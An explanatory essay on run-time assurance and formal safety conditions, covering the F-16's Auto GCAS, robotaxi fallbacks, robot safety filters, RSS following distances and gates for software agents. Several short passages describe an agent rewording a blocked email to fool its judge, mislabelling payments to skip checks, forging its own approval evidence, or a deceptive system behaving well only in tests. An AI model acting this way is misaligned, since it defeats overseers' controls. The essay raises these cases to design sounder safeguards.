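The best evidence that run-time assurance works outside the laboratory comes from the F-16 fighter. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

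Here the pilot is the primary controller. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now, including the delay before the controls respond, the roll and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. It takes over only at the last moment when the recovery would still work, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

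#### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked their requirements in an order that looks odd for a safety system:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

The first requirement means, for example, that the system stays off during aerial refuelling or when a sensor it relies on has failed. The second matters because pilots can switch the system off, and it then can't prevent any collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, an automatic climb with no ground nearby, would probably make pilots switch it off.

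To find out what pilots would tolerate, researchers had them fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. In the new tests, researchers instead measured the time left before the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the terrain. They found that pilots don't consider the system a nuisance if it acts with less than 1.5 seconds left, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

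This leaves very little room for error. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, as saying that a pilot's override of 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude during hard recoveries. Giving pilots full power to override the system therefore reduced its protection. Hobbs and colleagues' requirements still let a pilot interrupt a recovery, and being able to turn the system off helped win pilots' trust.

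#### Saves and nuisances

The US Air Force first fitted the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, and the numbers have risen over the years, so the total may now be higher. Lockheed Martin makes the system and has an interest in a high count, but its figures are only one aircraft and one pilot above the Air Force's.

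Deciding whether the system saved a pilot requires judging what would have happened without it. In the Arizona incident, according to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. The student might have woken in time without help, but this is unlikely because the ground was seconds away. The overall case for the system is strong because 75% of F-16 pilot deaths had come from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Based on past accidents, the designers aimed to prevent 98% of such crashes.

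Nuisance activations are much less well documented. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises a study of about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018. In the first year, the system made many errors, pilots' trust was moderate at best, and some units flew with it switched off. In the second year, trust rose as stories of saves spread, but pilots also worried about a new kind of nuisance activation. By the third year, engineers had a fix on the way and trust was very high. Lyons gives no rate of nuisance activations per flight, so readers cannot calculate from these results how many unwanted manoeuvres occurred for each save.

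Auto GCAS also protects only against collisions with the ground. Mid-air collisions caused about 24% of F-16 losses, and a system that protects against both has had to wait for a suitable data link between aircraft.

Autopilots in light civilian aircraft usually pull up at less than twice the force of gravity. Such a gentle recovery has to start earlier than a sharper one, so it is more likely to annoy the pilot. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports tests of a version that could choose among several escape paths, such as a turn along a valley, which may still be possible when a straight climb is not. Over 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours, the system had few nuisance activations and avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents. The tests also found critical deficiencies in the software, and 61 hours is far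 too short to estimate how often a rare failure would occur.

Control barrier functions may offer another way to reduce nuisance activations. In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) adjust the barrier to the aircraft's flight conditions so that the system doesn't intervene too early.

### Take-off decision speed

Sometimes a machine has to give up one way back in order to reach another. An airliner accelerating for take-off can at first brake to a stop on the runway, but eventually it is going too fast to stop before the runway ends. Before every take-off, the crew calculates the speed at which this happens, called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot brakes, but above V1 the pilot continues the take-off on the remaining engines, because the aircraft can still climb safely but may no longer be able to stop.

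V1 depends on the conditions that day. An aircraft moving at 70 m/s (about 136 knots), whose pilot takes two seconds to react, needs 957 metres to stop if it can brake at 3 m/s². On a wet runway where it can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 1,365 metres, so the crew must decide at a lower speed.

The crew must also be able to finish the take-off after losing an engine at V1. If the aircraft is so heavy that the lowest speed for continuing is above the highest speed for stopping, it can do neither between those speeds. The crew then has to reduce the load or use a longer runway. They work this out before the take-off because there is no time to calculate it during the take-off.

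Other irreversible steps can use the same method. A robot that pours molten metal should finish checking the mould before it tilts the ladle, since stopping halfway may ruin the casting and block the equipment with solid metal. Someone has to work out in advance when the step becomes irreversible, and how the robot should respond to a fault before and after that point.

### When stopping is the problem

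Driverless cars have an apparently simple backup, which is to stop. SAE International's standard for driving automation calls the target state a minimal risk condition, defined as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The definition allows a stop at the kerb, or in a traffic lane if the car can't get any further.

A stopped car is safe for its passengers only if nobody runs into it, and it may be dangerous for people elsewhere. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights in large parts of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked the streets. Waymo later said that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it's safe to go. This is a sensible precaution for a single car, but during the power cut hundreds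 of cars sent requests to the same staff at once, and the answers came late.

The problem continued in 2026. On the Fourth of July, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one drove over a lit firework and caught fire (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who spent 50 minutes stuck behind two Waymo cars at an intersection before calling the police.

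Emergency crews suffer more from such delays than other drivers do. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*; Leong, 2026, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*). In San Francisco, responders complained of blocked routes and slower response times, and a city supervisor called for fines (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*).

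These incidents show that the usual definition of minimal risk is too narrow, because it includes the risk of a crash but not the risk to a patient in an ambulance that the stopped car delays. They aren't enough to conclude that driverless cars should stop less often. A car that keeps driving when it can't handle the situation could kill someone, and the reports don't compare the delays with the crashes that stopping may have prevented.

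Moving a stopped car out of the way can also do harm. In October 2023, another vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but still struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over is normally the better choice after a collision, but a backup manoeuvre depends on the car's perception just as ordinary driving does, and the software had misjudged what kind of collision it was.

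The cars that ran out of charge show that a car can avoid every collision on a trip and still end up unable to move. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that existing methods concentrate on immediate dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. It proposes checking whether a high-level command, such as a choice of route, leaves the rest of the mission feasible, including whether the car can still reach the remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within the remaining budget. For an electric taxi, one such check would be whether it can still reach a charger if the roads are jammed.

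### Robots that learn to reset themselves

In a factory or laboratory, a robot often has to put things back before it can try again. A robot that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts, and a person has to reset the scene whenever it knocks an object out of reach.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies (learned rules for choosing actions) at the same time. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy returns everything to the start. The reset policy also learns a value function, which estimates how well it could do this from any given state. If the forward policy is about to enter a state with a low estimate, the system aborts the attempt and the reset policy takes over. The method greatly reduced manual resets and led to fewer unsafe actions that ended in irreversible states.

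This is run-time assurance with a learned backup and a learned monitor. It needs no equations for how objects move, which is useful for tasks such as folding cloth, but it offers no proof of safety. The value function is an estimate from experience, so it can be badly wrong about a state the robot has never visited. The system partly accounts for this by treating uncertainty as a reason to abort.

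More recent work applies the same idea to camera images. A latent safety filter compresses images into a list of numbers, often 512 or more, and learns from data how this list changes when the robot acts. It then estimates which states lead to failure. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tests such filters on a robot that has to lift a bag without spilling its contents. A filter that intervened only at the last moment prevented the spill, but it also stopped the robot from lifting the bag, which is a false block.

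A barrier function could correct the motion instead of stopping it, but it must be able to rank two safe actions by how safe they are. The usual training method labels each state only as a failure or not. The resulting safety estimate stays nearly flat until failure is close, then drops suddenly, so the filter gets no useful warning. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the steepness of the safety estimate grows in proportion to the steepness of the labels. To get a smooth estimate, developers therefore need labels that measure how close a state is to failure.

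### Safety filters for robots that take instructions

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in words and produce movements. Such a model can follow a request to put a cup on a shelf without being programmed for that task, but nothing in its training guarantees that the arm will avoid a vase on the way. *Large Language Models in the Loop* notes that using language models to set the terms of control gives up the formal guarantees of classical methods. It treats a safety filter between the model and the motors as the core mechanism for overriding or adjusting the model's commands.

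*VLSA* (2025) adds a filter of this kind without retraining the model. At each step, the model proposes how fast the robot's hand should move and turn and what its gripper should do. The filter represents the scene's geometry with ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and builds a barrier function from them using the camera image and the instruction. It then sends the safe command closest to the one proposed.

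As a simplified example, let *h* be the distance from the hand to a vase minus a margin of 5 cm, and let α(*h*) be 2 × *h* per second. If the hand is 25 cm away, *h* is 0.20 metres and the hand may approach at up to 0.4 m/s. At 15 cm, the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at 5 cm it is zero. The hand can still move sideways at any speed, so the model can often finish its task by going around the vase. However, if the camera's estimate of the vase's position is off by 6 cm, the hand may touch the vase while the filter still calculates a positive *h*. If the camera doesn't detect the vase at all, the filter has no ellipsoid for it and doesn't limit the hand's approach.

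Some rules also depend on what the objects are, not just on geometry. For example, holding a full cup over a laptop is a bad idea even if the two never touch. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which proposes a filter guided by the model's own attention to the scene, cites earlier work by Brunke and colleagues that used barrier functions for such semantic constraints.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares several ways to get these rules into the filter. In a 2025 system by Feng, Zhang and Bansal, a language model translates an instruction into a structured specification, a vision system finds the objects mentioned, and a filter enforces the specification in real time. Another design uses a vision-language model to update the set of forbidden states and recalculates the filter while the robot is running. The paper's own method trains a single filter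 in advance and gives it the rule as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a sentence, so the filter can adapt to a new instruction immediately, without recalculation.

The last approach is the most flexible but the hardest to check. An engineer can read a structured specification and see that "keep liquids away from electronics" has become a rule about cups and laptops but not about vases. The engineer can't read an embedding this way, and has to discover the omission by testing the robot with a vase. In either design, the mathematics can guarantee only that the robot obeys the rule as the filter represents it.

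## Turning a vague requirement into a checkable condition

A robot's safety filter can enforce a rule only if someone has written it in a form the filter can evaluate, and the same is true of a gate that controls a software agent. Suppose a company tells its accounts agent to make only reasonable payments and never to send sensitive data to the wrong people. An employee would roughly understand this, but the gate needs a condition that is true or false for each payment or email, so someone has to define "reasonable" and "sensitive".

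### Why some requirements resist formal statement

Words like these are open-textured, meaning they have clear cases on either side but no agreed boundary. German traffic law, for example, lets a driver overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found a court ruling that set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks. They found no figure for cars, so they used the truck figure for those too. This threshold is precise, but a different court could have chosen another.

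Other requirements are clear but depend on facts that the system can't observe. A car must stay far enough back to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. The right distance depends on the other car's brakes and tyres and on the road surface under each wheel, and the following car can't measure most of this. An accounts agent has the same problem with "pay only for goods that have arrived" if the warehouse records deliveries on paper.

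Nobody can list every exception in advance either, and a formula can't improvise as a human driver can when it meets one that isn't listed. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes a car ahead that hits a fallen boulder and stops faster than its brakes would allow, and a cargo of slime eels spilled across the road.

Rules can also conflict. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time (a zipper merge). Esterle and colleagues found that these rules contradict each other because the law doesn't make the zipper merge an exception to the right of way. Courts often divide the blame for accidents during such merges.

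Finally, harm may depend on events after the action. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. A full definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on so many facts. Likewise, sending a customer list to a contractor does no harm if the contractor deletes it after use, but the gate must allow or block the transfer before anyone knows whether that will happen.

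This is harder for agents because their tasks keep changing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts them with phone apps, which do a fixed set of things, so a developer can set their permissions once. An agent's user describes each new task in ordinary language, and the right permissions change with the task. Engineers still have several ways to get a checkable condition, and most gates need more than one.

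### Using a measurable bound

Even if nobody can say exactly which actions are acceptable, the company may be able to describe a smaller group that certainly is. For example, it could replace "reasonable payment" with "at most €500, to a vendor we have paid three times before". If it is willing to accept every payment that meets this condition, the gate can work without a definition of "reasonable". This rule will cause false blocks, because many larger payments are reasonable too.

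The best-developed example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Tort law requires people to take "reasonable care". RSS expresses one interpretation of this duty as five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, and then translates the rules into formulas.

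The formula for following another car assumes the worst case within stated limits. The front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. Let *v*ᵣ and *v*f be the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ the rear car's response time. Let *a* be the most the rear car accelerates during that time, *b* the least it brakes afterwards, and *B* the most the front car brakes. Then:

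1. During the response time, the rear car covers *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v*ᵣ + *a*ρ.
2. It then needs (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* to stop.
3. The front car stops within *v*f²/2*B*.

The rear car must come to rest behind the front car, so the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *v*f²/2*B*

or zero if this is negative. Only the final positions matter here because RSS assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one (*b* < *B*). Once their speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

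Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for a response time of 0.5 seconds before braking at 4 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres during the response time, reaching 21 m/s, and another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 40.4 metres.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake by at least *b* after its response time. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a condition paired with a response. The condition uses only current measurements, so the car can check it now instead of predicting whether it will stay safe. The response keeps the car safe if it begins while the condition still holds. This pairing suits run-time assurance, where the monitor can test the condition and the backup controller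 can carry out the response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to prove that cars following the RSS rules for speed and distance along the road don't collide.

RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes a collision. The guarantee does not rule out all accidents, because a car with others on every side can't stop them from driving into it.

#### The dispute over the assumptions

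The proof depends on figures that nobody knows exactly. If the front car in the example can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a car that kept the 40.4-metre gap will hit it. A larger assumed value for *B* prevents this but lengthens the gap, up to 65.4 metres if the car ahead is assumed to be already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that normal traffic could not flow with gaps that long. They want regulators to set the values, which define what each driver may assume about the others.

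Koopman and colleagues examined the formula in a project funded by Intel, where Weast worked. They found that it can miss a collision when the rear car has better brakes. For example, if the braking figures above are swapped, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the rear car gains 1.9 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so they would collide if the initial gap were smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover such cases.

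Their other objection is harder to address. They calculated the safe gap between two cars at 25 m/s for different combinations of brakes and road surfaces, and the results ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres. A car that always allowed for the worst case would keep too long a gap to be useful on a dry road. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a safe gap for each. The car would use probability only to decide which category it is in. This keeps the gaps practical, but if the car mistakes ice for wet asphalt, it will use the gap proven for wet asphalt, which may be too short for ice.

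Critics also dispute how RSS assigns blame. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that a driver who departs from the prescribed response may help other road users, so it is doubtful that the departure should count against the driver. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that the cautious RSS distances classify many avoidable near-crashes as unsafe. This is acceptable for a car in service but unhelpful to researchers looking for difficult situations that a good driver could survive.

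Hasuo notes that allowing the car to swerve as well as brake would shorten the gaps, but engineers would still have to write and prove a rule for each of a huge number of kinds of traffic situation. Hasuo proposes using the proved rules where they apply and relying on the main controller, without a proof, elsewhere. This is sensible, but the car is then provably safe for only part of its journey.

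### Putting a judgement inside a formal rule

Some rules have only one vague term. "No email with sensitive data may go to an outside address" contains a part that ordinary code can check, the address, and a part that needs judgement. The gate can keep the structure of the rule formal and ask a person or a model about the vague part:

outside(recipient) ∧ sensitive(text) → block

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which captures everything people might want in every context. An instruction in ordinary language that an AI system interprets as a whole is at level 2, while a rule in formal logic that uses a trained model to recognise certain concepts is at level 4. The level 4 rule is easier to check because an auditor can read most of it and measure how often the model misjudges those concepts.

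Those error rates can be misleading unless they are converted into daily counts. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails a day to outside addresses and ten contain sensitive data. A judge that misses 10% of the sensitive emails and wrongly flags 5% of the others will stop nine leaks and block about 50 harmless emails. That is more than five false blocks for each leak prevented.

*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) turns a term with no legal definition into a minimum gap that a car can check as it changes lanes. Chinese law allows a driver to change lanes only if this does not "impede" other vehicles. The researchers looked in recorded traffic for signs that the driver behind had reacted, such as braking harder than 0.7 m/s² or leaving the usual part of the lane. They also considered whether the gap was safe. The resulting minimum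 is 13.6 metres if both cars have the same speed, and 30.6 metres if the car changing lanes is 5 m/s slower.

This version of the rule missed eight violations but wrongly flagged 160 acceptable lane changes, a false-positive rate of 24%. Yu and colleagues want regulators to use the monitor but acknowledge that regulators have little tolerance for false accusations. A 24% rate might be tolerable for warning drivers but not for fining them.

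A measured error rate also holds only for cases like those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a system optimises against it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting a blocked email may find wording that the judge approves even though the message still contains the sensitive data.

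### Defaults with exceptions

Another approach is to state what should normally happen and then list the exceptions, as in SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. A typical rule requires a care robot to open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. A second exception can override the first, so that the robot opens the curtains anyway if the user is very distressed. A nurse or a lawyer can read such a rule and suggest what is missing without learning a programming language.

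Esterle and colleagues treated traffic law in a similar way. They split each rule into a premise, which states when it applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. They then added the opposite of each exception to the premise. The German ban on overtaking on the right becomes

always (¬diverging lane ∧ ¬acceleration lane ∧ ¬dense traffic ∧ (¬built-up area ∨ motorway) → no passing on the right)

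where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Each exception then needs a definition of its own. The law gives no figure for dense traffic, so the researchers counted traffic as dense when at least eight other vehicles were within 20 metres.

If an exception is missing, the default applies without warning. Refusal is therefore the safer default for risky actions, because a forgotten exception then blocks a legitimate action instead of allowing a harmful one. The agent also shouldn't supply the facts that trigger an exception. If urgent payments can skip a check and the agent decides which payments are urgent, it can avoid the check by labeling a payment urgent.

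### Priorities among rules

When two rules conflict, a list of exceptions may not settle which one to follow. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work on the overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia, that resolved such conflicts by giving some rules priority over others. Rulebooks for driverless cars extend this approach to everything the car should do. *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (2020) explains that a car must sometimes break one rule to achieve something more important, such as avoiding a collision, so a rulebook arranges the rules in a hierarchy.

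The simplest hierarchy is a strict, or lexicographic, order. The car chooses the action that violates the top rule least and uses the next rule only to break ties. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this order to planning a car's movements.

Ranking rules in a strict order makes decisions easy to explain, but it can't weigh a small violation of one rule against a large violation of another. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line. If the ban on crossing ranks above making progress, the car will wait for as long as the van is there. If progress ranks higher, the car may cross the line to save two seconds. The designer can add a rule in between, such as "do not stay blocked for more than a minute", but must anticipate the need for it.

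Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a rulebook for driverless cars, together with a smaller core of rules that a backup system would follow in unfamiliar situations. A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. Leaving two unranked is accurate when the law doesn't settle which takes priority, as with the zipper merge, but the car still has to act when they conflict.

### Comparing instead of defining

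Checking whether something has become worse is often easier than defining what is good. STRATUS, for example, commits a repair only if the service is no worse than when the repair began. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to an AI system that translates programs between programming languages. The new program must do what the old one did, so nobody has to write down everything it should do. But the translation will also reproduce any mistakes in the original.

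The standard of comparison can also be an imaginary person, such as the competent and careful human driver in United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes this standard checkable by replaying a dangerous situation. The other car moves as before, but a model of a careful driver now controls the braking of the car under test. If the model driver avoids the crash, the original car could have avoided it too. The result depends on how good the model driver is, so the researchers repeat the comparison with two other reference models, one of them RSS. They prefer their main model because it brakes harder as the danger grows, as people do, while RSS only classifies a situation as safe or unsafe.

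Comparing each version of a service only with the one before it can allow a slow decline. If each version can be 1% less reliable than the last, fifty updates can leave the service with about 61% of its original reliability. The gate should also compare each version with a fixed starting point.

### Checking the procedure

A company may be unable to define a legitimate payment but still know how its staff should approve one. The condition could require approval from two people, with the order and delivery note on file. The gate can check this exactly, and the records help an investigator later. However, a fraudulent payment with the right paperwork will pass.

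Two approvals are much better than one only if the approvers work independently. Suppose each would miss 10% of bad payments. If they judge separately, both will miss the same bad payment only 1% of the time. If the second person trusts the first, the figure stays at 10%. The evidence also has to be independent of the agent, because an agent that can write to the delivery records could create the note that its own payment requires.

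### Setting a probability threshold

Some requirements can't be met with certainty. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) explains that engineers usually define safety as freedom from unreasonable risk, while the general public may expect no danger at all. A driverless car can't remove all risk and still take people anywhere, so a law requiring absolute safety could keep such cars off the road. A threshold makes the accepted risk explicit. A gate might release an action only if the estimated chance of harm is below 0.1%.

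Small risks add up over many actions. An agent that takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. The operator therefore needs to limit the total risk per task or per day as well as the risk of each action.

A strict threshold is also very hard to verify. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a target of one death per billion hours of driving. They estimate that a road test would take about 30 billion miles and would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. Even then, a car that causes one death per billion hours on average would have about a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without causing any. They developed RSS partly because proof avoids this problem, although proof depends on the assumptions about brakes and drivers.

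### Refusing or referring when the answer is unknown

Sometimes the gate can't determine whether a condition is true because the vendor database is offline or the case is borderline. If the gate treats "unknown" as true, it may release a harmful action. A better design marks each condition as true, false, or unknown. The gate blocks the action if any condition is false, releases it if all are true, and otherwise refuses it for now or refers it to a person.

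*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes how German researchers worked with a manufacturer and a law firm to formalise 111 traffic rules for motorways. Because the rules contain vague terms, the team wrote two versions of each, one that detects only definite compliance and one that detects only definite violations. For "substantially higher speed", a difference of 20 km/h might count as definite compliance, 3 km/h as a definite violation, and 9 km/h as neither. Cases that neither version detects show how much vagueness remains, and a person's decisions about them can help to reduce it.

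Referral works only if someone is available to answer and the system can wait safely. Neither condition held for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

### Traffic law as a test case

Traffic law is a good test of these methods because it is public, it covers millions of drivers, and researchers can compare the rules with recordings of real traffic. Most of the work uses temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Some versions also include time limits. In *ProbGuard* (2025), the rule that a car should move off after a traffic light turns green has roughly this form:

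G((green light ∧ no obstacle) → F₍₀,₁₀₀₎ moving)

Here G means "always" and F₍₀,₁₀₀₎ means "at some point in the next 100 time units". *ProbGuard* then translates such rules into another logic so that a monitor can estimate the probability of a violation before it happens.

Researchers have covered only part of traffic law so far. Esterle and colleagues formalised six rules for German dual carriageways and deferred lane choice and right of way to later work. Yu and colleagues found that 25 of the 49 articles in the relevant chapter of China's traffic regulations concern how people drive. They divided these articles into 93 smaller provisions and monitored six, chosen partly because they could be tested with the recordings available.

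The results for Chinese motorways and junctions were surprising:

| Violation | Share of monitored cases |
|---|---|
| Breaking the speed limits | 95.1% |
| Following too closely | 84.5% |
| Changing lanes too close to the vehicle behind | 18.9% |
| Running a red light | 4.2% |
| Driving on a lane line for more than six seconds | 4.0% |
| Failing to give way when turning | 1.9% |

The two rules that drivers broke most often are the ones with exact figures in the law. They set a minimum speed of 100 km/h in the left lane and a minimum distance of 50 metres to the car in front. The motorways were congested, so hardly anyone could comply. One car was travelling at 55.5 km/h, 19.7 metres behind the car in front. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate close to 100% probably points to an error in the formula. Here, the formula most likely lacks an exception for heavy traffic, so a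 gate that enforced the minimum speed would have required drivers to speed up in a jam.

Yu and colleagues based several of the vaguer limits on what most drivers do. They set the limit for driving on a lane line at six seconds because 99% of recorded lane changes took less time. This approach avoids classifying nearly every driver as a violator, but it can also turn a common bad habit into the legal standard.

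The violation rates also depend on the researchers' assumptions, such as the reaction time used to calculate a safe distance. Esterle and colleagues found that about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind, and that drivers in the German recordings followed too closely about 8% of the time. An earlier study had found far fewer such cases of close following, which Esterle and colleagues attribute to the reaction time they included in the safe distance.

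Formal rules can improve driving as well as assess it. Ma and Yu (2023), in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, built a system that corrects a car's planned path when that path would break a formalised highway law. The system raised the car's overall compliance from 13.85% to 84.46% and eliminated the violations that the car actively caused. Yu and colleagues' monitor needed only about 1.3 milliseconds per check in a truck, so computing time isn't a serious obstacle.

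### How far formal specification can go

Dalrymple and colleagues want to take this approach much further. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, requires three components: a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't. They argue that testing alone is not enough for powerful AI, because testers can miss a serious fault and a deceptive system might behave well only during tests.

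The difficulty is specifying what counts as harm. The paper itself calls "harm" a vague term with borderline cases that people disagree about, and a proof can't settle those disagreements. If the specification leaves out a kind of harm, the verifier can correctly certify a system that causes it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about security policies. Enforcing a policy doesn't show that it expresses what people intended, and how to check this is still an open research problem.

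Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches to AI safety have this problem too, since most need some formal statement of what the system should aim for. This is largely true, but a faulty specification may do more damage when it comes with a proof, because people are likely to trust a system certified as safe.

They also suggest ways to avoid defining harm completely. One is to make the specification stricter than necessary, for example by requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. That might suit a system that only proves theorems, but an agent that pays invoices has to influence the world to do its job. Another is to specify the safety of the whole machine instead of each part. Engineers can require that a car not hit anything without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

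The proposal is most convincing for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Even for these tasks, the proof covers only what the specification includes, so a synthesiser that can't make any pathogen on a list might still make a dangerous one that isn't on it.

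A related objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan of *n* steps that is safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is about 90%. The formula is useful only if someone can justify ε, which is difficult when the model has to predict what people will do.

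Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of the proving, and also to propose and criticise specifications and find cases where two versions disagree. AI systems have since become much better at writing machine-checkable proofs, so the verifier now looks far less of an obstacle than it did in 2024. Progress on writing specifications has been slower. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* concludes that specification is still the bottleneck, and reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The survey also found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole plan.

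On this evidence, the critics are right about harm in general, and Dalrymple and colleagues are right that many useful conditions don't depend on defining it. An operator can already write a formal rule for payments or following distances, and can add a term that requires judgment if someone measures the errors in those judgments. Nobody has shown how to write a level 7 specification, but an operator doesn't need one to control an accounts agent.

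## Testing whether the condition says what was meant

A formal condition can be perfectly clear and still differ from what its author wanted. Suppose an online shop instructs its customer service agent to "refund orders under $100 unless a manager approves". A developer could turn this into either of two conditions for releasing a refund:

- order total < 100 ∨ manager approved
- amount refunded < 100 ∨ manager approved

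They give the same answer for most requests:

| Request | Limit on the order total | Limit on the amount refunded |
|---|---|---|
| $80 refund on an $80 order | Allow | Allow |
| $120 refund on a $150 order | Block | Block |
| $120 refund on a $150 order, with approval | Allow | Allow |
| $40 refund on a $150 order | Block | Allow |

Only the $40 refund distinguishes a limit on the refund amount from a limit on the order total. If the shop wanted to limit the refund amount but the gate limits the order total, customers who return one item from a large order will have to wait for a manager. If the error is reversed, the agent will issue partial refunds on large orders without the manager review the shop wanted.

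Read literally, the sentence also makes a manager's approval a reason not to refund. It doesn't specify what the agent should do with a large order that no manager has approved, although most people would assume it should refuse the refund.

### When a text and a rule agree

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard of correctness called mutual entailment, which requires the text and the formal policy to lead to the same decision in every state the system can reach. If the shop only refunds whole orders, the two refund conditions agree in every reachable state, so the choice between them doesn't matter until the shop introduces partial refunds.

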